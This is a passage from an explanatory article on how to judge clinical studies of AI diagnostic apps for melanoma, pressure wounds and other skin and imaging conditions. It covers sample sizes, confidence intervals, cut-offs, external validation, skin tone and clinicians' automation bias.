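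*AI-Based App Can Help Physicians Find Skin Melanoma* (Global Neurology Academy, 2024), a repost of the university's press release, quotes the study's leader, Magnus Falk, as saying that the app "missed no melanoma", but he is counting only the 11 invasive ones. Detecting 11 out of 11 gives a 95% confidence interval of 71.5% to 100%, so the app could still miss more than a quarter of invasive melanomas. According to the release, the paper's lead author co-founded the company behind the app.

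All these figures apply to lesions that a doctor already suspected. Melanomas that the doctors took for harmless moles never entered the study, so nobody knows how many of those the app would have caught.

The doctors recruited their patients in 2022, as one step in a sequence of studies. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* describes a smaller team's 2021 test of a prototype trained on 6,714 images. According to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, a randomised trial began in November 2025 and aims to enrol 3,000 participants at about 30 primary care centres in Sweden, Germany, Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia. Half the centres start with the app and half without, and they swap at the midpoint. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcome in May 2027 and plan to follow patients for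 up to five years.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that another skin cancer tool, DERM, went live in 18 English hospital trusts, where it discharges patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. Euronews' *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026) covers a December study in which none of ten AI apps met the benchmarks for accuracy.

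### How many patients a study of sensitivity needs

A team can work out in advance how many cases it needs. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out the usual method, Buderer's formula. It takes the expected sensitivity *S*, the margin of error *L* that the team will accept on either side, and the prevalence, which is the share of participants who have the condition:

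people with the condition = 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) ÷ *L*²

people in total = people with the condition ÷ prevalence

To estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.05², or about 73 people with the condition. If 5% of participants have it, the team must recruit about 1,460 people. If Stage 4 wounds were as common in a wound app study as in the Daejeon training photographs (7.6%), estimating sensitivity for them with the same precision would require about 955 wounds in total, roughly 20 times as many as the pilot had.

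These numbers are somewhat low because Buderer's formula uses the same shortcut that made the Daejeon interval look too good. If an app found 69 of 73 cases, the exact interval would run from about 87% to 98%, putting the lower limit 8 points below the estimate instead of 5. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which covers tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, gives a more cautious figure of 94 affected people for an interval 10 points wide. At 5% prevalence, a study would need 1,880 participants to include that many.

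The number of people needed also depends on the sensitivity the team expects, and a pilot is an unreliable basis for estimating that. The melanoma study's interval includes 85%. If that were the true sensitivity, a team would need 196 people with the condition, rather than 73, to estimate it to within 5 percentage points.

Readers can quickly recalculate a published sample size, and sometimes they will get a different number. The protocol for *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a 2026 study of a laboratory test for several respiratory infections, called for 1,463 participants. When the researchers redid the calculation from the protocol's own assumptions, they got 1,383 and couldn't say where the original number had come from. The error didn't matter because they had 1,482 usable samples. A bigger problem was that the calculation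 used an average prevalence of 10% across all the infections. The rarer ones would have produced too few cases, so the protocol also allowed stored and artificial samples. Teams that test wound apps can similarly add stored photographs of Stage 4 wounds, but these don't show how well the app works on pictures that nurses take during a busy shift.

A larger trial tested the skin cancer device DermaSensor on 1,579 lesions, 224 of them cancers, at 22 clinics in the United States and Australia (HCPLive, 2025). Its sensitivity was 95.5%, almost the same as Dermalyser's, but the confidence interval was about 6 points wide (91.7% to 97.6%) instead of 24. The device identified only 20.7% of the harmless lesions as harmless, and with so many lesions tested, this weakness is unlikely to be due to chance.

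### Ten nurses and 46 wounds

All the calculations so far assume that the cases are independent. In Daejeon, ten nurses assessed 46 wounds, an average of 4.6 each. If one nurse tends to hold the phone too far away, the app may assign the wrong stage to several of her photographs for the same reason. The fifth wound she assesses then adds less information than the first wound assessed by a new nurse would.

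Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping reduces the effective number of cases:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the average number of cases per nurse. The intracluster correlation, *r*, measures how much more alike two results are when they come from the same nurse. It is 0 if the nurse makes no difference and 1 if all of a nurse's results are the same. If *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 3.6 × 0.1 = 1.36, and the 46 wounds carry as much information as about 34 independent ones. The interval for accuracy widens to roughly 71% to 96%, and the upper bound for zero critical errors rises from 6.3% to 8.5%, even before we set aside the shallow wounds.

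| *r* | Design effect | Effective number of wounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 2.08 | 22 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 10 |

Jang and colleagues don't report *r*, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The true value could be lower, since whether an app gets a wound right probably depends more on the wound than on the nurse. The design effect also grows when a few users contribute most of the cases. Readers could check both if pilots published the number of cases and correct answers for each user.

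In the Munich pilot each nurse took part only once, so *m* is 1 and there is no design effect for nurses. But the nurses worked on seven wards, and colleagues on a ward share habits and equipment. If *r* for wards were 0.1, the 88 sessions would provide about as much information as 41 independent sessions. Observations can also be grouped by patient, as when one patient has several wounds.

The melanoma study included 253 lesions from 138 doctors, fewer than two each on average. If *r* were 0.1, its effective sample size would be only about 8% smaller. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, five dermatologists supplied 97% of the lesions. If five doctors each contribute 100 lesions and *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, and the 500 lesions provide about as much information as 46 independent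 ones. Adding more lesions from the same doctors would barely improve the estimate of how the app would perform with other doctors.

### Cut-offs and subgroups chosen afterwards

Most diagnostic apps calculate a probability and then compare it with a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more disease and raises more false alarms. If researchers choose the cut-off after they know the diagnoses, they can fit it to chance features of their sample, and the app will probably do worse on new patients.

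The choice of cut-off made a large difference in the melanoma study. The abstract of Papachristou and colleagues' paper gives a "maximum" sensitivity of 95.2% and specificity of 84.5%, the best combination available from any cut-off. But what doctors saw on the screen depended on a cut-off the team had set before the study. The results at that cut-off can be calculated from the counts in OncLive. The app still flagged 20 of the 21 melanomas, but it cleared only 140 of the 232 harmless lesions, a specificity of 60%. It therefore raised 92 false alarms, compared with 36 at the best cut-off.

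The choice of cut-off also affects how the app compares with the doctors, who had marked each lesion as highly suspicious or less so. Of the 51 they marked as highly suspicious, 12 were melanomas and 39 were false alarms. The app finds more melanomas than this with either cut-off, but it raises slightly fewer false alarms with the best cut-off and more than twice as many with the one actually on the phones. EBSCO's *Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Identification* makes the same criticism. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because they also sent the less suspicious lesions for investigation and so didn't miss the melanomas among them.

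The team had expected a specificity of 78% at its preset cut-off but got 60%. The interval around that result runs from about 54% to 67%, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. This is a useful finding about how the app performs in ordinary clinics, and a reader who saw only the 84.5% would miss it.

Marchetti and colleagues fixed their cut-off in advance, aiming for a sensitivity of 95%, and got 96.8%, with an interval of 91.1% to 98.9%. Jang and colleagues also fixed their app's threshold in advance, using stored images, and did not change it during the pilot, so the 40 correct answers out of 46 did not come from a threshold fitted to the pilot data.

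Subgroups cause similar trouble. An app that is right 87% of the time has a 50% chance of getting any particular five wounds all right. If a team divides 46 wounds by stage, body site, nurse and time of day, it will almost certainly find a group with a perfect score and probably one with a poor score, and it can easily invent an explanation for either afterwards. If a team runs 20 independent subgroup tests and the app really performs the same in every subgroup, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a "statistically significant" difference.

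Confidence intervals matter most for perfect scores in small groups. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that a version of DERM found all 58 melanomas at one hospital trust and all 18 at another. The intervals begin at 93.8% and 82.4%. Patients with the two darkest skin types had only one confirmed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, which DERM correctly referred. That is also a score of 100%, but the exact interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. A team should still publish such results, since leaving them out would hide how little evidence there is for those patients. It should name the subgroups it cares about before the study starts and, if they matter for safety, recruit enough people in each.

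### What a pilot's conclusions may say

A small pilot is a reasonable first step, because a team should know whether nurses can work the camera before it recruits 2,995 patients. Jang and colleagues say plainly that their study was not a definitive large-scale trial. With only 46 wounds, it was too small for its clean record to establish that the app is safe.

A pilot can still reveal an app that often makes critical errors. If the app made them on 10% of all wounds, a pilot of 46 wounds would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one. If the errors affected 10% of deep wounds and the pilot included 12 of those, the chance would be 72%. At a rate of 1%, it would fall to 11%. A pilot that finds no critical errors is therefore a reason to go on to a larger study, but if it finds even one, there is reason to stop and find out what happened.

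An accurate conclusion for Daejeon might read, "We observed no critical errors among 12 Stage 3 and Stage 4 wounds, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%", with the real number of wounds in place of the assumed 12. A team can write this sentence before recruiting anyone, using the number of deep wounds it expects to see. If the bound is too high to be useful, the team can recruit for longer, seek out more patients with deep wounds, or leave safety out of its conclusions.

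## Other patients, cameras and hospitals

If the Daejeon team had tested its app on 4,600 wounds instead of 46 and again got 87% right, the confidence interval would have been about 86% to 88%. That more precise result would still describe one intensive care unit, where trained volunteers photographed wounds that a nurse had already identified as pressure injuries. However many patients Daejeon adds, the interval won't account for differences between that unit and, say, a nursing home in another country with older phones.

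### Easier and harder cases

Any accuracy figure is an average over the cases in the study. Suppose an app recognises 98% of obvious deep wounds and 60% of borderline ones. In a hospital where 80% of the deep wounds are obvious, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90%. Where only 30% are obvious, its sensitivity is about 71%. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how difficult the cases are, though people often treat them as fixed properties of a test.

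Marri, Albadri and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence App (Aysa) in Dermatological Diagnosis*, tested a commercial skin app on 700 patients at a clinic in India. The app's first suggestion was right for 71% of patients overall. It was right for 97% of those with vitiligo, which causes pale patches, and 93% of those with acne, but for only 2 of the 20 with malignant tumours. A clinic that mostly treats teenagers with acne would therefore get a much better overall figure than a cancer clinic. The tumour result slightly understates the app's usefulness, because the app labelled most of the basal cell carcinomas as melanoma, a different cancer that would still lead the patient to see a doctor.

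### Prevalence

Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same everywhere, the predictive value would not. With Sheng and colleagues' wound app, a "deep" answer went from 88% likely to be right to 46% when deep wounds became rarer. The general formula for a positive answer is:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For an app with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 1,000 patients would give these results:

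| Patients affected | True alarms | False alarms | Positive answers that are right | Negative answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 99% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 99.8% |

Test sets often resemble the top row because researchers collect similar numbers of cases of each condition. If a hospital uses the app to screen everyone on admission, the results may be closer to the bottom row, where five out of six alarms are false. The 99.8% in that row is less impressive than it looks, because an app that cleared every patient would be right 98% of the time.

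### Diagnoses the app never learned

Jang and colleagues left deep tissue and unstageable pressure injuries out of their app because they had too few photographs of them. In a deep tissue injury, the damage lies under skin that may still be intact, and in an unstageable injury, dead tissue hides the depth of the wound. Together, these two kinds made up 24% of the 75 pressure injuries that Pinnekamp and colleagues recorded across both phases of the Munich study (14 deep tissue and 4 unstageable).

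An app that can only assign Stages 1 to 4 would get all 18 of those wrong. If the Daejeon app staged 87% of the other 57 correctly, it would get about 50 of the 75 right, or 66%. Even a perfect four-stage app would reach only 76%. The Munich team chose wards with many pressure injuries, so the share of injuries outside Stages 1 to 4 may be lower elsewhere, but most of the team's cases came from intensive care, where Jang and colleagues also ran their pilot.

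*Feasibility study of an AI-powered mobile app to support cutaneous leishmaniasis diagnosis* (Okita, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that judges whether a skin lesion looks like leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies. At two hospitals in the Brazilian Amazon, the app classified 61% of 206 lesions correctly. When the team excluded 69 lesions with diagnoses absent from the training images, accuracy rose to 76%.

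The unfamiliar diagnoses explain only a small part of the 15-point difference in accuracy. In the published counts, the app wrongly flagged 48 of the 69 unfamiliar lesions as leishmaniasis (70%), compared with 26 of the 45 familiar ones (58%). If it had done as well on the unfamiliar lesions as on the familiar ones, its accuracy on all 206 lesions would have been about 65%, so unfamiliarity accounts for about 4 of the 15 points. The rest came from the change in the mix of cases. Excluding the 69 unfamiliar lesions raised leishmaniasis from 45% to 67% of the sample, and the app correctly identified 92% of leishmaniasis lesions.

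The team calls the smaller sample the "ideal-world" scenario. A health worker can't make the same exclusion, because she doesn't know the diagnosis when she takes the photograph.

### Skin tone

The redness of a Stage 1 pressure injury can be hard to see on dark skin. A model trained on photographs of light skin may miss it there, and testing the model on more patients with light skin won't reveal the problem. Jang and colleagues name skin pigmentation among the reasons their results may not apply at other institutions.

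Images collected from many hospitals can still cover a narrow range of skin tones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based pressure injury staging*, gathered photographs from 59 Chinese hospitals, but all the patients belonged to one skin-tone group, and the team advises caution in using the app for people with other skin tones. Developers of popular skin apps have also mostly trained them on images with little variety in skin tone, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*. Stanford University has published 656 photographs with varied skin tones and laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, which a team could use for a first check of its app before recruiting patients.

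Many studies don't report the results needed to tell whether a tool works less well for some patients. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a 2026 review of AI for fungal skin infections, covers 13 studies of tools that read photographs or magnified images of the skin. None gave separate results by Fitzpatrick type, which classifies skin into six groups by how it reacts to sunlight and is often used by researchers as a measure of skin tone.

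### Phones, lighting and the person taking the photograph

Phone cameras adjust colour, contrast and sharpness automatically, and each phone model does so differently. Staging depends partly on colour, since yellow or black tissue in a wound is a sign of depth. A new phone or a warm bedside lamp could therefore change the app's answer for the same wound.

Like Guo and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues removed many of the photographs that would test this, dropping 734 of their 2,637 images (28%), mostly for low resolution. On a ward, the app can reject poor pictures. Okita and colleagues, for example, included a separate model that detects blur and prompts the user to take another photograph. They also recorded whether each picture was taken with an iPhone 11 or a cheaper Motorola, but did not publish separate results for each phone.

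An app's accuracy also depends on who takes the photographs. In Daejeon, the nurses had standardised training in taking photographs, and the app's instructions were to hold the phone 5 to 15 centimetres from the wound. In Jiaxing, trained nurses followed a set protocol. Suppose an app stages 90% of good photographs correctly and 60% of poor ones. If trained nurses take a poor photograph 5% of the time, the app's accuracy is 88.5%. If temporary staff who have never seen the instructions take one 30% of the time, it falls to 81%. Health workers who used the leishmaniasis app asked for guidance on standardising their photographs.

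*From ABCD to AI*, a 2026 paper on melanoma that summarizes other people's studies, suggests how large these effects could be. It describes apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% in tests on existing images that often struggle to reach 80% when members of the public use them, and it lists phone cameras, lighting and backgrounds among the causes. The patients usually differ between the two settings as well as the photographs, so we can't attribute the whole gap to image quality.

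### Changed referral patterns

Patients usually reach a specialist centre because somebody thought they needed a specialist. Okita and colleagues tested their app at two referral centres, where 45% of the lesions were leishmaniasis, but they intend it to help community health workers decide whom to refer. At the centres, 53% of the app's positive results were correct. If only 5% of the patients a community health worker photographs had the disease, an app with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 660 of every 1,000 patients, and only 46 of those would have leishmaniasis.

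The World Health Organization developed its Skin NTDs app for front-line health workers in places with few dermatologists. NTDs are neglected tropical diseases, such as leprosy. In Kenya, 40 health workers in five counties used a version with AI for five months and uploaded 605 photographs. Carrion, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues (2025) compared the AI's answers with a consensus diagnosis by three independent dermatologists in *OP44 Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Health Technology For Improved Access To Dermatological Care*. That consensus was a stronger reference standard than either wound pilot used, and five counties offer more variety than one ward. More than 90% of the photographs in the app's library show dark skin, according to the 2025 review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for skin-related neglected tropical diseases (skin NTDs)*.

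The AI's accuracy was 80%, but only for diseases with more training photographs. The review describes the same study without that qualification, as covering 605 patients and showing about 80% sensitivity, so a reader could think the app finds four out of five cases of any disease it covers.

Carrion and colleagues also report that the app reduced referrals to specialists, though their conference abstract gives no counts. Fewer referrals could mean fewer unnecessary journeys or more missed disease. To find out which, a dermatologist would have to examine some of the patients who were not referred. The reduction may also not be due to the AI. *Frontline Health Workers' Perspectives* describes an educational part of the app, with pictures and advice on diagnosis and treatment, that could have reduced referrals instead.

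Once referrals change, later accuracy figures from the specialist clinic come from a different group of patients. If health workers treat the easy cases themselves, the clinic sees harder ones, and the app may seem to have got worse. If they send home everyone the app clears, the clinic never sees the patients the app wrongly cleared, so the app may seem to miss nothing. *Potential of the World Health Organization's Skin NTDs App* (Sall, Jockers and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to test the app in Senegal, which would at least show whether the Kenyan results hold in a second country.

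### From stored images to the wards in Munich

Several of these mechanisms probably acted together in Munich. Brehmer, Seibold and colleagues (2025) describe the model's development in *Fine-Grained Classification of Pressure Ulcers and Incontinence-Associated Dermatitis Using Multimodal Deep Learning*. They used 1,555 stored images from two German university hospitals and kept a fifth for testing. Pinnekamp and colleagues then measured the model's performance on the wards. Both teams reported F1, a score that combines sensitivity and predictive value.

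| Task | Stored images, F1 | Stored images, accuracy | Wards, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the two conditions apart | 93% | 94% | 86% |
| Grading pressure injuries | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grading dermatitis | 53% | 57% | 29% |

The teams calculated F1 for the grades differently. Pinnekamp and colleagues pooled the right and wrong answers from all categories into a single score, which equals accuracy when a model gives every image exactly one category. Brehmer and colleagues must have averaged separate scores for the categories, because their F1 scores are lower than their accuracy figures. Accuracy on stored images is therefore the closer match for the ward score, though not an exact one, since the ward app hid answers when its confidence was low. On that comparison, the score for grading pressure injuries fell by 28 points instead of 20.

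The four category scores from the wards average 0.25 for pressure injuries, but two of them are zeros based on only three wounds, one at Stage 1 and two at Stage 4. The whole collection of stored images had only 25 pressure injuries at Stage 1 and 27 at Stage 4, so its test set would also have had only about five of each.

Chance probably doesn't explain the fall in the app's score for grading pressure injuries. A score of 0.55 on 33 wounds corresponds to roughly 18 correct answers, with a confidence interval of about 36% to 72%, well below 83%. The dermatitis result is a reason for concern but not firm evidence of a decline, because it comes from only 12 wounds. If the app graded four of them correctly, the interval would run from 10% to 65%, which includes the 57% from the stored images.

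A change of hospital can't explain the app's poor results, because LMU Hospital in Munich had supplied some of the training images. The mix of wounds did change, with Stage 3 making up 68% of the stored pressure injuries but only 36% of those on the wards. A program that always answered "Stage 3" would have dropped from 68% to 36% accuracy even if the photographs were no harder. But the mix doesn't fully explain the results, because the app also did badly on Stage 3 wounds, with an F1 of 0.29.

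One possible reason is that the training data had no separate categories for deep tissue and unstageable injuries, so the team counted them as Stage 3. Across both phases, the study included 18 of these injuries and only 9 true Stage 3 wounds. An open wound looks different from a bruise under intact skin, which may make it hard for a model to give both the same label.

The stored images were probably also easier. Brehmer and colleagues used only images on which at least two of three experts agreed. The hospital usually photographed wounds with digital cameras, whereas nurses in the pilot used phones and tablets.

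The reference standard also differed. For the stored images, it was a consensus grade, which two wound experts working alone matched for only 70% and 72% of pressure injuries. On the wards, it was the judgment of a single bedside assessor, and any mistakes by that assessor would also have lowered the app's score.

### The Tsinghua eye clinic

A team at Tsinghua Changgung Hospital in Beijing designed an eye clinic around AI and found that image quality and staff habits both affected the results. *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026) describes five AI agents, in use since November 2025, that collect the patient's history, prioritize examinations, support diagnosis and treatment decisions, and help with follow-up. Ophthalmologists remain involved throughout.

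The AI was at first poor at finding diseases such as glaucoma in eye scans. It improved markedly after specialists added 1,426 clear, correctly labelled images, according to Nield (2026) in *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened*, which reports on the team's paper in *Nature Medicine*. These images helped more than the original training set of almost 27,000, which were lower in quality and less completely labelled. The AI then reached an AUROC above 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0.93 does not mean that 93% of diagnoses are correct.

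Even so, staff hardly used the system. Five months after it started, they used it in 41 of that month's 1,113 examinations (3.7%). The team then reduced the clicking and typing required, and the next month staff used it in 259 of 1,126 examinations (23%). Without a comparison clinic, we can't be sure that the simpler design caused the whole increase.

Low use also makes accuracy harder to judge. If staff use an AI in one examination out of 27, they may be choosing quiet days, cooperative patients or unusually puzzling cases. Its accuracy on those patients could be quite different from its accuracy on the hospital's patients as a whole.

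### What a proper external validation requires

External validation requires test patients from places that did not supply the training data, however many hospitals a study uses. Zhou and colleagues pooled images from 59 hospitals and divided them at random, nine tenths for training and one tenth for testing, so the same hospitals could supply images to both sets. They acknowledge that this was not external validation and plan to do one. They could have trained the model on the images from 50 of the hospitals and tested it on those from the other nine. Random division tends to overstate how well a model will work elsewhere because, as *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* explains, the model may work well only on images from the same setting, devices and patients.

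A model's performance can drop considerably at other hospitals. Of the 13 studies in the review of fungal skin infections, nine tested their tools only on internal data, and only one had complete external validation. The model in that study had an AUROC of 0.98 on its developers' own data, but 0.82 in testing that covered 342 patients at three independent institutions. This means that in pairs of one affected and one healthy patient, the model ranked the healthy patient higher 2% of the time on the developers' data and 18% of the time at the other institutions.

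The software version has to stay fixed because a result applies only to the version that produced it. The team should record the version number, the cut-off and the instructions for taking photographs before the first patient enrolls. If the developers retrain the model halfway through, as the Tsinghua team did to good effect in its clinic, they have a new model and need to test it from the beginning.

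Including consecutive patients prevents staff from choosing the cases that suit the app. The team should also record everyone it leaves out and the reason. Okita and colleagues began with 386 lesions and excluded 145 (38%) that had no final diagnosis. If doctors were less likely to order laboratory tests for lesions that looked harmless, the remaining sample would contain too many suspicious ones. A team can avoid this by arranging the same reference standard for every patient in advance.

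Several sites are necessary because a single new hospital may happen to be an easy one. A study of a wound app might sensibly include a university hospital, a district hospital, a nursing home and a community nursing service, each using its own phones and staff. The team should publish a result for each site. Suppose an app is right for 92%, 91%, 89% and 68% of wounds at four sites of equal size. The average is 85%, but no site's accuracy is close to that, and the manager of another nursing home needs to know whether the 68% came from the nursing home.

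A report on a wound app should also give results by stage, skin tone and phone model, with a confidence interval for each, and should include the wounds that the app can't name. The team has to plan for this when recruiting patients. If 10% of patients have dark skin and 10% of wounds are Stage 1, a study of 1,000 wounds would include only about ten Stage 1 wounds on dark skin. To learn whether the app can detect redness on dark skin, the team would have to recruit extra patients with dark skin and Stage 1 wounds, and report them separately so that they don't distort the overall figure.

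## How clinicians act on the app's answer

An app can be equally accurate at two hospitals and still help patients more at one of them, because treatment depends on the stage the nurse records after seeing the app's answer. She may accept a wrong answer or overrule a correct one. Researchers therefore have to measure the accuracy of the nurse and app together, since they can't calculate it from the app's accuracy alone.

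### One hundred wounds

Suppose a nurse staging by eye gets 70 of 100 wounds right, and an app gets 87 right. The nurse's accuracy when using the app depends on which wounds each gets wrong and on what the nurse does when their answers differ.

| Nurse alone | App | Wounds | What the nurse does after seeing the app's answer | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | Keeps her answer | 62 |
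| Wrong | Right | 25 | Accepts the correction for 15, ignores it for 10 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer for 5, switches to the app's for 3 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | | **82** |

With the app, the nurse gets 82 wounds right, 12 more than she would alone but 5 fewer than the app. She gains 15 by switching to the app's answer when it is right and loses 3 by switching when it is wrong. She would get 87 right if she accepted every answer, 95 if she switched only when the app was right, and 62 if she switched only when it was wrong.

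The best possible result also depends on how much the nurse's and the app's mistakes overlap. If the nurse had been wrong about all 13 wounds that the app got wrong, even perfect judgement about which answer to trust would have given only 87 correct answers.

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, a 2026 study, reports how often a language model's help changed radiologists' diagnoses. The radiologists worked from written descriptions of brain scans, with and without the model's help. Of 500 cases, they were right both times in 362 and wrong both times in 10. The model's help turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 104 cases and a right one into a wrong one in 24. Accuracy rose from 77% to 93%, but those percentages alone don't show that 24 cases got worse.

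An accurate model can also make almost no difference to how well doctors perform. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

### Automation bias and unwarranted rejection

The table includes three wounds that the nurse staged correctly before switching to the app's wrong answer. Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's answer despite good reason to doubt it, would explain those switches. She also ignored the app's correction on ten wounds. That may have been the opposite mistake, unwarranted rejection, which means overruling or ignoring a correct answer without good reason.

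Automation bias can also make people overlook things. If an app stages a wound but shows no warning about infection, a nurse may stop looking for signs of infection. Researchers call this an omission error, as opposed to a commission error, which is accepting a wrong answer. Omission errors are harder to count because a nurse can make one without clicking on anything.

The rate of automation bias depends heavily on the denominator. The app misled the nurse in the example on 3% of all wounds, but on three of the eight wounds (38%) where she was right at first and the app was wrong. The 3% would fall if the app became more accurate, even if she accepted its mistakes just as readily.

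A hospital also cannot judge staff by how often they change their minds. The nurse switched to the app's answer for 18 wounds. She would have finished with 88 right answers if all 18 switches had been corrections, but with 72 if 8 of them had been mistakes.

### What a pilot can observe

A live pilot can record the app's answer, the nurse's final answer, the time between the two and her reason for any override. If she also records her own view before seeing the app's answer, and a specialist supplies the reference standard, the team can fill in the whole table.

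Clinicians' reasons for changing their answer are worth collecting because they can show whether someone looked again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's reading. Some said they changed a mammogram's category because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their first judgement. Trust in the AI was the main reason when they changed only how confident they were. A nurse who writes "I looked again and saw fat in the wound" has checked the app's answer, but one who writes "the app is usually right" may not have.

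An app can affect care even when clinicians override it. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of tools that work from patient data rather than images. Clinicians who disregarded a prediction often ordered another test or consulted a colleague because of it. But an emergency doctor in one of the studies said of a sepsis score that "most of us ignore it", because it didn't help them decide what to do next. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies and found that opaque systems and too little training were among the barriers to trust. A hospital can't identify which of these problems it has if its pilot records only the number of overrides.

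Some features of a pilot probably make staff look more careful than they will be later. One is having nurses record their own stage first, as in Daejeon. In Munich, Pinnekamp and colleagues had an observer present during wound care, and people who know they are being watched may check more thoroughly. Two weeks is also too short to show which habits staff will form. A nurse may check every answer from a new app at first, then stop checking after a few months without an obvious mistake, or she may lose interest and stop using the app.

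Small pilots also give staff few wrong answers to accept or reject. The Daejeon app made only six errors. Jang and colleagues don't report how the nurses responded to them, but even if the nurses had rejected all six, the result would have been compatible with staff accepting up to 39% of wrong answers (the one-sided 95% bound).

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can get around this shortage by choosing cases that the AI gets wrong, or by making up wrong answers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans to check for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. On ten of the scans, commercial AI software had marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart.

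| Readers (three in each group) | False alarms rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI | The same, with AI | Real aneurysms found, without AI | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 69% | 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 97% | 97% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 94% | 97% |

With the AI, the inexperienced readers found every real aneurysm, but they also recommended a further MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 without it. The AI made little difference to the very experienced readers' accuracy, though all three groups worked faster with it. Each group had three people, so one unusually trusting trainee could account for much of the effect on the inexperienced group. The team had shown the readers five correct AI findings beforehand to build their trust, which may have made them less wary.

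In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), twenty trainee radiologists in Turkey read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that matched the experts' view and one with a deliberately wrong estimate that contradicted it, and each trainee saw only one version. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 77% of cases with correct estimates and 45% of cases with wrong ones. Senior trainees did so in 91% and 89%. The cases were written reports, so the experiment didn't test how people read images. It also had no cases without AI advice, so the juniors' 32-point gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice.

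The same caution applies to an older mammography experiment that *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises. Readers' accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced readers and 46% for very experienced ones, so experience doesn't always protect readers as well as it did in Kim and colleagues' study.

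To measure harm alone, we need to know what people thought before they saw the advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment, participants interpreted X-rays before and after receiving an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. These losses are much smaller than the gaps in the breast experiments, perhaps partly because the participants had already committed to an answer.

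Time pressure can make wrong advice more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but the rate of automation bias, in which participants gave up a correct first estimate for wrong advice, was about 7%. A time limit didn't make automation bias more common, but it made the resulting errors larger because participants relied more on the AI's estimate.

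None of these experiments involved nurses staging wounds, so the size of the effect for a wound app is unknown. The experiments still give a team good reason to report results separately for new and experienced staff.

### Where assistance helped

The largest of these comparisons showed a clear benefit. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists read 658 lung tissue cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, a net gain of about 450 correct answers over 5,264 pairs of readings. The median time per case fell by 18%.

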